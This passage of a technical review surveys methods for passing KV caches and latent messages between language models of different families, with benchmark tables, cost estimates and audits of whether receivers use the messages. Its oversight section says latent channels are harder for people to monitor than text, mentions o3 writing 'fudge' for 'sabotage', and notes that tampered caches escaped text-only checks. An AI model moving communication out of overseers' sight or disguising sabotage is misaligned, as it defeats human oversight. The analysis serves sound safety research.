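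where C_n is the receiver's cache and S_m is the sender's at the matching layer. C2C pairs the last layers of the two models, then the second-to-last, and so on. To find the sender's counterpart of a receiver token, it runs the token's text through the sender's tokenizer and, if that gives several pieces, uses the one that covers the most text. A learned gate switches the correction on or off at each layer. Training uses only the loss on the receiver's response, with 500,000 OpenHermes examples.

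The receiver's own cache is essential. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a converted version of the sender's cache, accuracy on four multiple-choice tests averaged 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the converted cache to the receiver's own instead gave 44.9%, and the gates raised this to 48.0%.

Matching tokens is impossible if the two models have read different documents. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, deal with this by pooling. A learned query q scores every key in the sender's cache, softmax turns the scores into weights a_i, and the summary is the weighted average

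a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …,

where the x's are first the keys and then the values. The version for different documents, LCF-X, pools each passage separately and then combines the results into one summary per layer and KV head. Every position in the receiver's cache gets the same summary, although the correction also depends on the entry already there. Rossi and colleagues tested LCF-X only between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B.

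*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes XKV, a translator that pools the receiver's cache as well as the sender's, keeping one to three summaries per layer and head. A learned linear map converts the sender's layers to match the receiver's layer count. XKV then builds one memory vector for each receiver layer from both sets of summaries. Each position in the receiver's cache queries these vectors and gets its own correction. The weights that produce the corrections start at zero, so before training the receiver behaves as it would without the translator. XKV has about 4.6 million parameters.

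Lee and colleagues, who compared the cache formats of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, argue that one conversion rule may not suit every token. Their mixture of translators has several translators and a gate that chooses among them for each token. If z is the sender's cache entry for a token, the output is

Σ over the chosen translators m of g_m(z) T_m(z),

where the weights g_m add up to 1. The method translates only a selected window of layers, and the receiver then replays the context to complete its cache. In tests between two copies of GPT-2, the loss was highest when the window was very early or very late. An early error has many layers in which to grow, and a late one leaves few layers in which the receiver can correct it. An additional loss therefore compares the receiver's hidden states ĥ during the replay with the states h it would have had after reading the text itself:

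L_CC = Σ over the layers after the window's first layer of ‖ĥ − h‖².

Interlat, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), transmits the sender's last-layer hidden states instead of a cache. An adapter converts them into vectors in the receiver's embedding space, and the receiver computes its own cache from these. Interlat therefore doesn't need to match layers or KV heads, but last-layer states mainly represent the next word and may have lost some of the earlier content. Like all these methods, it is largely limited to models whose internal states are accessible.

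### From Mistral to Qwen

The table gives percentage accuracy for Chen and colleagues' translator from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. GSM8K, MATH-500 and ARC-Challenge correspond to the training tasks. The translator had no training on the other three, which test general knowledge, medicine and elementary science.

| Test | Qwen3 alone, with the question | Question and text message | Question and translated cache | Text message only | Translated cache only |
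|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 79.6 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 78.3 | 91.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| MedQA | 47.7 | 54.2 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 41.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 |

When Qwen3 had the question, the translated cache beat Mistral's text message on all six tests. But on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, Qwen3 scored 10 to 13 points higher with no message than with Mistral's text. Mistral's mistakes may have misled Qwen3. Compared with no message, the translated cache raised Qwen3's scores on five tests and lowered its score on OpenBookQA.

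The results when Qwen3 was not given the question are better evidence of communication, because it had to get the whole problem from the cache. A GSM8K answer is a number that is hard to guess, so a score of 65% means that translation between the families preserved the quantities in many of the problems. In Cárdenas Piepereit's much smaller experiment, by contrast, only the kind of question seemed to get through. The translated cache beat the text message on the three tasks the translator was trained on but lost on the other three, by 11 points on MedQA, so the translator had evidently not learned to convert every kind of content equally well.

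Mistral could also have sent Qwen3 the question as text, which scores higher than the translated cache on five of the six tests (see the first column of the table). The exception is MATH-500, where the translator's training on algebra solutions may have led Qwen3 to set out its answers better.

Translation within the Qwen3 family worked better. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and the question hidden, the same receiver scored 91.4% on GSM8K and 64.6% on MedQA. Across the six tests, it scored 16 to 27 points lower with the cache from Mistral. The change of family explains only part of that gap, because a cache from Qwen3-14B also led to lower scores than the one from Qwen3-8B on every test, including 82.5% on GSM8K.

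### Between Qwen, Gemma and Llama

Fu and colleagues tested C2C across families with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. With Llama-3.2-1B as the sender, C2C averaged 46.6% accuracy over four multiple-choice tests, compared with 42.4% for a text message and 37.0% for the receiver alone. With Gemma-3-1B as the sender, they reported results only for MMLU-Redux, where C2C scored 45.9% and text 41.4%.

These gains did not carry over to the larger models in Chen and colleagues' study, where C2C from Mistral lowered Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score from 82.4% to 51.8%, although it raised the MedQA score from 47.7% to 58.2%. In the study's same-family pairs, receivers using C2C wrote answers of about 80 to 170 tokens, while those using dense alignment wrote 400 to 500. Short answers do little harm on a multiple-choice test but probably reduce accuracy on problems that need several steps. When the receiver could not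 see the question, C2C from Mistral scored 2.7% on GSM8K, but C2C was never meant for that setting.

XKV has the broadest cross-family comparison with text. The sender and receiver both saw the question, and each got part of the evidence. The test covered all nine sender-receiver pairings of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on five question sets, for a total of 45 settings. XKV averaged 52.4 and text averaged 48.9 on a scale that mixes accuracy with F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

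Three of the nine combinations pair a model with itself. The six that cross families average 52.5 with XKV and 49.1 with text, so the same-model pairs did not inflate XKV's overall lead. The table gives the average over the five sets for each of these six and includes LCF-X, which Liu and colleagues extended to work between different architectures.

| Sender → receiver | Text | LCF-X, extended | XKV |
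|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 56.3 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemma → Llama | 55.8 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 45.9 | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| Llama → Qwen | 49.3 | 49.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 43.0 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama → Gemma | 44.3 | 38.9 | 43.0 |

XKV beat text by 3.5 to 6.4 points in the four pairs where Gemma was not the receiver. When Gemma was the receiver, XKV tied with text from Qwen and lost to text from Llama. On HotpotQA, Llama's text messages brought Gemma to an F1 score of 41.5, while XKV reached 35.0. Each experiment ran only once, so differences of about a point could be chance.

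The mixture of translators has a different baseline, the receiver reading the source text itself. Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 4B. In the table, accuracy is the average of three tests with fixed answer options, and F1 is the average of two tests where the answer is a phrase from a passage.

| Sender → receiver | Accuracy, source text | Accuracy, translated cache | F1, source text | F1, translated cache |
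|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Gemma | 43.4 | 43.3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama → Qwen | 71.6 | 71.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gemma → Llama | 67.4 | 57.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 71.6 | 66.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Qwen → Llama | 67.4 | 66.2 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 43.4 | 41.0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

On average, the receivers scored 57.6% with the translated cache and 60.8% with the text. Scores dropped most with caches from Gemma. The biggest single drop was on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, where Llama's score fell from 71.7% to 44.3%. The high scores are partly due to processing by the receiver's own layers during the replay.

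In four pairs, the F1 score was higher with the cache than with the text. A translated cache can't contain more of the passage than the passage itself, so something else must have improved the answers. Qwen's low score with the text suggests that it often wrote more than the short phrase the test called for, and training may have corrected this. That can't be the whole explanation, because a translator from Qwen to Qwen left the score at 0.21.

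Lee and colleagues also ran two of the other methods on the same six pairs. Interlat averaged 39.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.12. These are the only cross-family results for Interlat here, and they come from the developers of a competing method. C2C averaged 36.9% accuracy, but Lee and colleagues tested only the version that replaces the receiver's cache, and that version had already failed in Fu and colleagues' own test.

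### How much the sender matters

If a receiver depends on the message, a better sender or a better translation should usually raise the receiver's score. With XKV, the choice of sender made little difference. Each receiver's average score varied by at most 1.7 points across the three senders, and Gemma's varied by at most 0.2. Changing the receiver changed the average by up to 20 points.

When the models sent text, Llama, the largest of the three, was the best sender for every receiver, and the gap between the best and worst senders was 3.6 to 3.9 points. With XKV, Llama was the best sender only for Qwen, and the worst of the three when the receiver was another copy of Llama.

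One explanation is that XKV's sender only has to read a few passages, which a small model can do nearly as well as a larger one, whereas sending a text message also requires it to pick out and write down the relevant facts. Another is that the receiver makes little use of the sender's content, and most of the gain comes from training on similar questions. The paper's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the ablations remove parts of the design that involve the receiver's cache but never remove the sender, and the paper reports no score for a receiver without a message.

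Fu and colleagues did run such tests for C2C. The table gives the average for Qwen3-0.6B on their four multiple-choice tests.

| Training and sender | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, no sender | 37.0 |
| Receiver fine-tuned, no sender | 41.5 |
| C2C, second copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4 |
| C2C, Llama-3.2-1B as sender | 46.6 |
| C2C, Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude from the last row that a different sender contributes something of its own, since it beats the second copy by 1.5 points. But nearly all of the gain over the untrained receiver was available without a different model, and with Llama as the sender, the advantage over a second copy was only 0.2 points. The large step from fine-tuning to C2C with a second copy shows that the trained correction itself is useful, wherever the cache comes from. (A later audit of C2C tested the receiver's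 use of the message more directly.)

Dense alignment shows the same pattern as long as the receiver has the question. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 44.2% alone, 83.4% with a cache from Qwen3-8B, 82.6% with one from Qwen3-14B and 79.6% with one from Mistral. Mistral is probably too weak at mathematics to account for the 35-point gain, since its text messages raised the score by only two points.

An experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B suggests that a receiver that already has the question needs very little of the cache it is sent. Chen and colleagues set all but 10 of the cache's 288 KV heads to zero. The receiver still scored 88.3% on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% with the full cache, and ten heads chosen at random worked just as well. When the receiver didn't have the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 heads and recovered only with more.

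The choice of sender makes a large difference in the cross-model tests too when the question is hidden. GSM8K scores were 91.4% with Qwen3-8B as the sender, 82.5% with Qwen3-14B and 65.0% with Mistral. The ranking doesn't match the senders' ability, so it more likely reflects how well each translator preserved the question.

### What the translators competed against

A comparison with text depends on what text the receiver gets. In most of these studies the sender wrote a message, even when it could have forwarded its source.

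| Method | Text that the receiver got for comparison | Did the study also test the source text? |
|---|---|---|
| C2C | The sender's analysis of the question, about 80 tokens in one pair | The receiver already had it |
| LCF-X | The sender's message about its five paragraphs, up to 200 tokens | Yes |
| XKV | The sender's message about its part of the evidence | No |
| Dense alignment, two agents | The sender's message, about 900 to 1,080 tokens in the Qwen3 pairs | Yes, as the receiver alone with the question |
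| Dense alignment, three agents | Both senders' complete documents | Yes |
| Mixture of translators | The source text | Yes |

Rossi and colleagues' test shows how much the choice of baseline affects claims about speed. They divided the ten paragraphs that accompany each HotpotQA question between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B. With LCF-X, the receiver produced its first token after 48 milliseconds. With a text message of up to 200 tokens, it took 410 milliseconds, mostly because the sender had to write the message first. The paper's claim of an 8.5-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. A receiver given all ten paragraphs took 18 milliseconds, so forwarding the text gives the fastest first token for a source of this length. LCF-X finished its answers slightly sooner than the receiver with all ten paragraphs, after 94 milliseconds rather than 117, but that time also depends on the length of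 the answers.

LCF-X was still more accurate, with an F1 score of 35.1, compared with 32.7 for the longest text message, 30.0 for all ten paragraphs and 24.6 for the receiver's own five. But a compressed summary of half the paragraphs can't contain more evidence than the full text, so much of the advantage must come from the translator's training on about 70,000 HotpotQA questions. The receivers that used text had no such training. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate transfer from "tuned adaptation of the receiver".

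The same imbalance affects Chen and colleagues' test with three agents, all of them Qwen3 models. Two senders each had one document needed for a HotpotQA question, along with some irrelevant ones. With Qwen3-8B as both senders and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, exact-match accuracy was 56.0% with translated caches and 23.8% when the receiver got both senders' documents as text. The translator had trained on about 20,000 similar questions. The receiver's text score also rose 12 points, to 35.9%, when it got the same documents directly, without labels for the agents they came from, so the text baseline was probably far from its best.

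The written messages in the same-family tests look weak too. Without the question, Qwen3-4B answered only 23.7% of ARC-Challenge correctly using Qwen3-8B's messages, about the same as guessing, but 75.4% using Mistral's. Qwen3-8B is the stronger model, so its messages may have left out the answer or put it in a form the receiver couldn't use. The paper reports that dense alignment beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 same-family comparisons without the question, but this is little evidence of how well-designed text messages would perform.

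None of these studies gave the receiver the source text and also trained the receiver, or a small module attached to it, on the same examples as the translator. That comparison would show how much of the advantage comes from the cache. The closest equivalent is the fine-tuning in Fu and colleagues' test, but that receiver already had the whole question, so the sender had no private information to pass on.

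Translation could still save computation when the source is long and the receiver would otherwise have to process all of it, but the messages are much larger. For the Qwen3 pairs, Chen and colleagues estimate that each translated cache takes 27 to 30 megabytes, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for each text message.

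## Can one shared interface serve many model families?

A trained translator connects one sender to one receiver, in one direction. For each of N families to send messages to every other, developers need N(N − 1) translators. With a shared format, each family needs only two adapters, one to convert its states into the format and one to convert the format into its states, for a total of 2N.

| Families | Pairwise translators | Adapters to and from a shared format | New translators if one more family joins | New adapters if one more family joins |
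|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues' translator from Mistral to Qwen3 has about 300 million parameters, so 90 translators of that size would have 27 billion in total. Each model has to learn a shared format only once, as it does English. But the format has to suit every family at the same time, and anything it can't represent doesn't reach the receiver.

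### A shared space for caches

Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, built such a format for KV caches at Google DeepMind. If T_A→S is model A's adapter into the shared space S and T_S→B is model B's adapter out of it, then B receives

T_S→B(T_A→S(cache of A)).

A's adapter combines a token's keys from all of A's layers into one vector of fixed length, and does the same with the values. The shared space has no layers, so nobody has to match A's layers to B's. B's adapter learns to produce the keys and values for all of B's layers from these two vectors. Each adapter is a transformer, usually about a quarter the size of the model it serves.

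The experimenters keep both models frozen and train the adapters by giving B, the receiving model, a translated cache for the first part of a text and having it predict the rest. Adding a loss for reproducing the receiver's own cache, as Chen and colleagues did, made predictions worse. In one direction, the prediction loss rose from 3.41 to 3.63. Without this added loss, the models' tokenizers also don't have to match, at least in principle.

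In practice, the tokenizers did match. Dery and colleagues used only Gemma-2 models with 100 to 400 million parameters, which they trained themselves on English, Russian and Spanish text. The models varied in size, training data and random starting weights, but the study included no tests between model families.

One of its experiments still helps explain why raw caches fail. It used two 200-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives each model's loss on the second part of a text, where lower is better.

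| Cache for the first part of the text | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| Copied without conversion | 4.941 | 3.967 |
| Converted by linear maps, 269 million parameters | 3.090 | 3.110 |
| Converted by adapters, 238 million parameters | 3.076 | 3.110 |
| Converted by adapters, 645 million parameters | 3.056 | 3.076 |

With an unconverted cache, the typical probability that model 1 gave to the right next token fell to about a sixth of its usual value. Converting the cache with the linear maps removed almost all of this loss, as one would expect if the two models represented much the same content in different coordinates. So a shared design and training data did not give these two models the same coordinates, and something more must explain why Qwen3-4B could use Qwen3-8B's raw cache.

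The receiver predicted better from the larger adapters' output than from its own cache, but this isn't evidence that the other model contributed anything. A model's predictions also improved when its own cache was translated into the shared space and back. The adapters are trained networks that add computation, and the largest set had more parameters than the two models combined.

Dery and colleagues also tested whether a new model could join. They used adapters to connect three models that differed in their random starting weights. They then froze those adapters and trained a pair for a fourth model, using only the second and third models as partners. The fourth model could then exchange caches with the first, and quality was only slightly lower than between models that had trained together. So in this narrow setting, the code works for a pair of models without training on that pair, which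 an ordinary translator can't do. The fourth model still needed its own adapters, and it had the same design, vocabulary and training data as the others.

The number of adapters grows in proportion to the number of models, but the number of routes grows with the square of the number of models. Three models have nine routes, counting those from a model back to itself, and ten have a hundred. Training can sample these routes, and with one route per training step, the average loss over all nine was 3.53, compared with 3.46 for the models' own caches.

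The only cross-family results in this report for this design come from Lee and colleagues, who compared it with their own mixture of translators. Across the six routes between Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, it averaged about 11% on three multiple-choice tests, and it scored 0% on three of the routes. Guessing would score much higher, so the receivers were probably not producing valid answers. However, the design also scored 0% from Llama to Llama and from Qwen to Qwen, where there is no difference between models to overcome. The cause may therefore be how Lee and colleagues trained or ran it, so these results are weak evidence about whether the design can connect families.

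### Messages through the image input

In *Vision Wormhole*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a shared format on models from four families. Their system works with vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors that the language model receives among the word embeddings. The system puts messages in the positions where the picture vectors would go, because training has already taught the language model to use vectors there that don't correspond to any word.

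The sender first runs for a number of steps without writing text, much as in LatentMAS. An encoder compresses the resulting series of vectors into a message of 1,026 vectors with 512 numbers each, however long the sender's prompt was. A decoder on the receiver's side turns the message into a change Δ to the vectors of a fixed dummy picture:

image input = dummy picture + g × Δ,

where g is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The receiver then processes the result as it would any picture.

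The encoder and decoder together form a codec, and each model's codec is trained without any other model. The frozen model first reads a text normally, then receives the codec's version of it through its image input. Training adjusts the codec until the model's hidden state and next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt are about the same in both cases. This training took 400 steps, each using two texts from a pool of 3,000.

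Because the codecs are trained separately, their messages have different coordinates. One model serves as the reference, and every other model gets two linear maps with offsets, one into the reference's coordinates and one back. Liu and colleagues fit these maps on the messages that all the models produce for 300 shared texts, using the same ridge regression formula that Heo and colleagues used for caches. Ten families would need ten codecs and 18 of these small maps.

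The four models were Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemma-3-4B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. They worked in teams of a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge, and only the judge wrote text. Five teams combined two of the models and one combined all four. Over nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 6.0 percentage points higher than when the same teams exchanged text, and the teams ran 1.69 times as fast. Accuracy rose most on the two programming benchmarks, by 13.3 and 11.1 points. On the other seven, the average gain was about 4 points.

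The team of four is the best evidence for the shared format. Each agent received messages from all earlier agents, so there were six sender-receiver pairs. Whichever model was the reference, three of those pairs combined models whose messages had never been fitted directly to each other.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether messages between Qwen and Gemma preserve the content of a particular text. They compared the receiver's state after getting a message with the state it would have had after reading the text itself. On new texts, a message made from the same text brought the receiver closer to that state than a message made from a different text did, in both directions. Some text-specific content therefore passes between these two families.

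It is less clear how much the teams depend on that content. Liu and colleagues give full results for two teams using a version of the system whose codecs were trained on only 90 texts. In both teams, Qwen was the critic and judge, and the planner and refiner were either Gemma or SmolVLM2. The table gives average accuracy across the nine benchmarks.

| Planner and refiner | Teams exchanging text | Teams using Vision Wormhole |
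|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 45.2 | 53.8 |

Replacing Gemma with SmolVLM2 lowered the team's score by 7.5 points when the models communicated in text, but raised it slightly when they used latent messages. Perhaps SmolVLM2's internal states are more useful than the text it writes, or perhaps Qwen solves most of the problems itself and loses accuracy only when a weak partner's text misleads it. The choice of sender hardly affected XKV's scores either.

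### Adding and updating models

*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* describes a system that is less general than the title suggests. It covers three fixed routes: Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B to Gemma-2-2B, and Llama 3.1-70B to Qwen2.5-7B. Each route has its own trained translator, and the three don't share a format. Connecting an eleventh model family to ten others this way would require training 20 new translators, one in each direction for each of the ten.

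| | Shared cache space | Vision Wormhole | Context-reuse layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | One family, small Gemma-2 models | Four families | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on three fixed routes |
| Can a new model join? | Yes, tested with a fourth Gemma-2 model | Yes by design, if it accepts images | Only one partner at a time |
| What joining requires | Two adapters | One codec and two linear maps | A translator for each partner and direction |
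| What an update to one model would require | At most two new adapters | A new codec and two new maps, more if the model is the reference | At most a new translator for every route the model is on |

The last row is inferred from the designs, since none of the experiments described here updated a model and then tested its old adapters. The old adapters might still work, since some but not all of the updates in Tao and colleagues' tests left older caches usable. A developer would have to test each update. If the adapters failed, a shared format would require replacing two of them, while connecting ten families directly could require replacing up to 18 of 90 translators.

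Updating Vision Wormhole's reference model is a bigger problem, because every other model's maps lead to that model's coordinates. One solution would be to keep the old messages for the shared texts as a permanent standard and fit the updated model to them like any other member. The project's web page, *The Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the shared reference as a single point of failure and says the team did not test what happens if it drifts or someone attacks it. The page also notes that models without image input would need a different way to take part.

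### The cost of sending a message

A shared format reduces the number of translators, but the system still has to move the messages. For a model with 32 layers and eight KV heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and value and two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A thousand tokens need about 131 megabytes. The same passage as English text takes up around four kilobytes, so the cache is more than 30,000 times as large.

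A Vision Wormhole message always contains 525,312 numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 1.05 megabytes, as much as the cache for eight tokens. The table shows how long each message would take to send at the full speed of each of three network connections.

| Connection | Cache for 1,000 tokens | Vision Wormhole message | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 10.5 s | 84 ms | 0.3 ms |
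| 1 gigabit per second | 1.05 s | 8.4 ms | 0.03 ms |
| 100 gigabits per second | 10.5 ms | 0.08 ms | Under 0.001 ms |

As a formula, Liu's condition for a transfer to save time is

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject.

Here t_saved is the time saved on writing and reading text, S is the message size, B is the connection speed and t_align is the time needed to convert the message.

The context-reuse study's measurements allow a rough estimate of how fast a connection must be for sending a cache to save time over sending text. Gemma-2-2B took 40 milliseconds to process a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, while converting and inserting another model's cache took 16. If these times also applied to the 131-megabyte cache, the transfer would have to finish within 24 milliseconds, which requires about 44 gigabits per second. Only the fastest of the three connections in the table meets this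 requirement. On the gigabit connection, sending the text and letting the receiver process it would be about 25 times as fast as sending the cache.

The time saved also depends on whether the sender had to process the text anyway. The context-reuse study reports that Qwen2.5-7B was ready after 138 milliseconds with a cache from Llama 3.1-70B, compared with 899 when it processed the prompt itself. The 138 milliseconds don't include the 7,328 that Llama needed to produce the cache. A system that ran Llama only to produce the cache would take more than eight times as long as Qwen alone, with 44.0% accuracy instead of 45.7%. The transfer makes sense if Llama has already processed the same document for another reason.

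A shared format has an advantage when one message goes to several receivers. The sender converts its state once and sends them all the same numbers, whereas pairwise translation needs a separate conversion for each receiver's family.

### Access to internal states

All these methods require access to the internals of both models. Liu attributes the field's recent growth partly to open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, which provide that access. Companies that keep their weights private generally give outsiders the model's output, not its hidden states or caches. They reuse caches internally, for instance to avoid reprocessing a customer's repeated prompt, but the caches stay on their servers.

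Training most translators would require more than access to the models' states. Dery and colleagues' adapters learn from how each change in the message affects the receiver's predictions, and calculating that requires the receiver's weights. Vision Wormhole needs less cooperation, because each company could train a codec for its own model in private and then share only that model's messages for a common set of texts. Closed models from competing developers could in principle communicate this way without either developer revealing its weights.

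Both companies would have to accept some risk. Liu lists leaks of private information from internal states as one threat. He or she advises organisations to treat latent messages from outside as untrusted input, check where they came from, and keep a way to fall back on text.

### Readable messages and human oversight

Agents that communicate in text leave a record that people can read. Systems that combine closed models from several vendors will probably keep such a record for now, because their models can only communicate with each other in text. If vendors agreed on a shared latent format, these systems would no longer need to use text.

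A vendor that runs all the agents has the weights of every model. If the agents are copies of one model, it doesn't need a translator, and its fast connections make large messages practical. So latent communication is easiest in the systems that outsiders are least able to inspect. Teams of open-weight models from different developers are an intermediate case, since anyone can access their states but someone still has to train the adapters.

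A person can question a strange word in a text message, but needs another tool to interpret a latent message. Readable messages still don't guarantee good oversight. Words can drift in meaning, as when o3 wrote "fudge" for "sabotage", and the text may leave out what determined the sender's decision.

Liu proposes a compromise in which each latent message comes with a short readable statement that is cryptographically linked to it. This protects against tampering in transit. Liu cites work by Brito and Baquero in which checks on the text alone missed altered caches, but integrity checks on the transmitted data caught them. But integrity checks can't show that the statement accurately describes the vectors, and a sender with a valid signature can still send something harmful.

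A shared format might make monitoring easier than pairwise translation. With 90 translators connecting ten families, a monitor would have to interpret messages in ten internal formats. With Vision Wormhole, a separate model with its own codec could receive a copy of every message and describe it in words. The description would be useful only if it included whatever in the message influences the receiver, and it could miss the content an overseer most needs to know.

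## Do the reported gains show that the receiver used the message?

With XKV, each receiver scored almost the same whichever model sent the message. With Cache-to-Cache (C2C), using a second copy of the receiver as the sender produced most of the gain. These results are surprising if the gains came from what the sender knew. Higher accuracy can't settle whether they did, because it could have other causes. A trained translator may have learned part of the task, such as how to format an answer, and would then help whatever cache it received. The extra vectors may also happen to put the receiver in a state that suits the test. And if the receiver could have solved the problem alone, a right answer doesn't show that it used the message.

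### Signalling and listening

Researchers met the same problem earlier with small trained agents. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, argue that communication requires both positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or is about to do, and positive listening, where the messages change what the other agent does. In a referential game, success is enough to show both, because the receiver has no other way to identify the item. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that this does not hold in environments where communication plays only a supporting part, and that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages.

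Lowe and colleagues produced such a case. Two agents saw a fresh table of random payoffs in each round, exchanged symbols, and then chose their actions at the same time. To measure signalling, the experimenters calculated how much an agent's message m revealed about its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

which is 0 if the two are unrelated. In the smallest game, the score was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. But when the experimenters replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, all through training, the score was still 0.198. Nobody could have been listening in that version. In the normal version, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

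The signals were a by-product of using one network to compute both the action and the message. Its last layer had already sorted the inputs by intended action, so the messages reflected the action too. When separate networks computed the two, the score dropped to 0.028. The agents also had little to gain from the messages, because the payoffs already provided about as much information. A language model that has read the question before it receives a message is in a similar position.

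### Mismatched, zeroed and random messages

Almost any large block of vectors in a language model's cache will change its output, so it is easy to show that the receiver responds to a message. Experimenters replace the message to test whether its content matters, which is harder to establish.

| What the receiver gets instead | What this removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The whole message | Also removes any effect that every message would have |
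| Zeros in the same shape | All content | The receiver may fail because the input is abnormal |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | All content | The same, and usually worse |
| A message made from another example | The match between message and question | The wrong content may mislead the receiver |
| A message about irrelevant facts in the same format | Only the facts needed for the answer | Possible only if the sender has facts that the receiver lacks |

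Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. The mismatched-message control largely avoids this problem. The experimenter shuffles the messages so that each question gets one produced for a different question. The receiver still gets the same well-formed messages over the whole test, so any fall in accuracy must come from pairing them with the wrong questions.

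The total effect of a message then splits into two parts:

A_right − A_none = (A_right − A_mismatched) + (A_mismatched − A_none),

where each A is the receiver's accuracy with the message named. The first bracket is the pairing effect, which depends on getting the right message. The second is the generic effect, which a message about something else would also have.

A large pairing effect doesn't necessarily mean that the right message helped much. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Dream-7B, a model that writes by repeatedly revising a partly masked answer. Each copy had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and a trained adapter passed four short vectors between them. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly without a message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with a mismatched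 one. The pairing effect is therefore 34.0 points, but the right message raised accuracy by only 8.2 points over no message, while the mismatched one lowered it by 25.8. Both changes show that the receiver used the message's content, but only the 8.2-point gain is a reason to add the channel.

### What a one-point change can hide

Two audits in the summer of 2026 applied these controls to LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their KV caches. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) gave each receiver the right cache, no cache, or a cache of about the same length from another question in the same test. They ran the mismatched condition with four different caches per question and averaged the results. The effects in the table are in percentage points.

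| Test and model | Questions | Total effect | Effect of a mismatched message | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

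In the first row, the total change is small because two effects nearly cancel. Receiving any cache lowered the 4B model's score by about six points, and the right content restored about five of them. The confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. On MATH-500, both models gained overall, but more than half of the 4B model's gain and about four-fifths of the 8B model's also appeared when the cache came from a different problem.

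The samples are small. Zhang and Emu ran each model once on MATH-500, and one question changes the score in the last row by 2.5 points. The pairing effect in that row could easily be zero, and all the intervals for ARC-Challenge include zero. The results are good evidence that a total can hide opposing effects, but weak evidence about how those effects change with model size.

Zhang and Emu also tested whether the message had to come from a separate agent by letting the receiver produce one for itself through the same channel, with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10 points better with the sender's message (interval 2.5 to 20 points). So content about the right question can be useful even when the receiver could have generated it alone.

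### Facts that only the sender knows

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) began with a test that the receiver could not pass alone. The sender read four newly invented statements of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver was given one of the signal words and had to say which of four names went with it. The names were random strings, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

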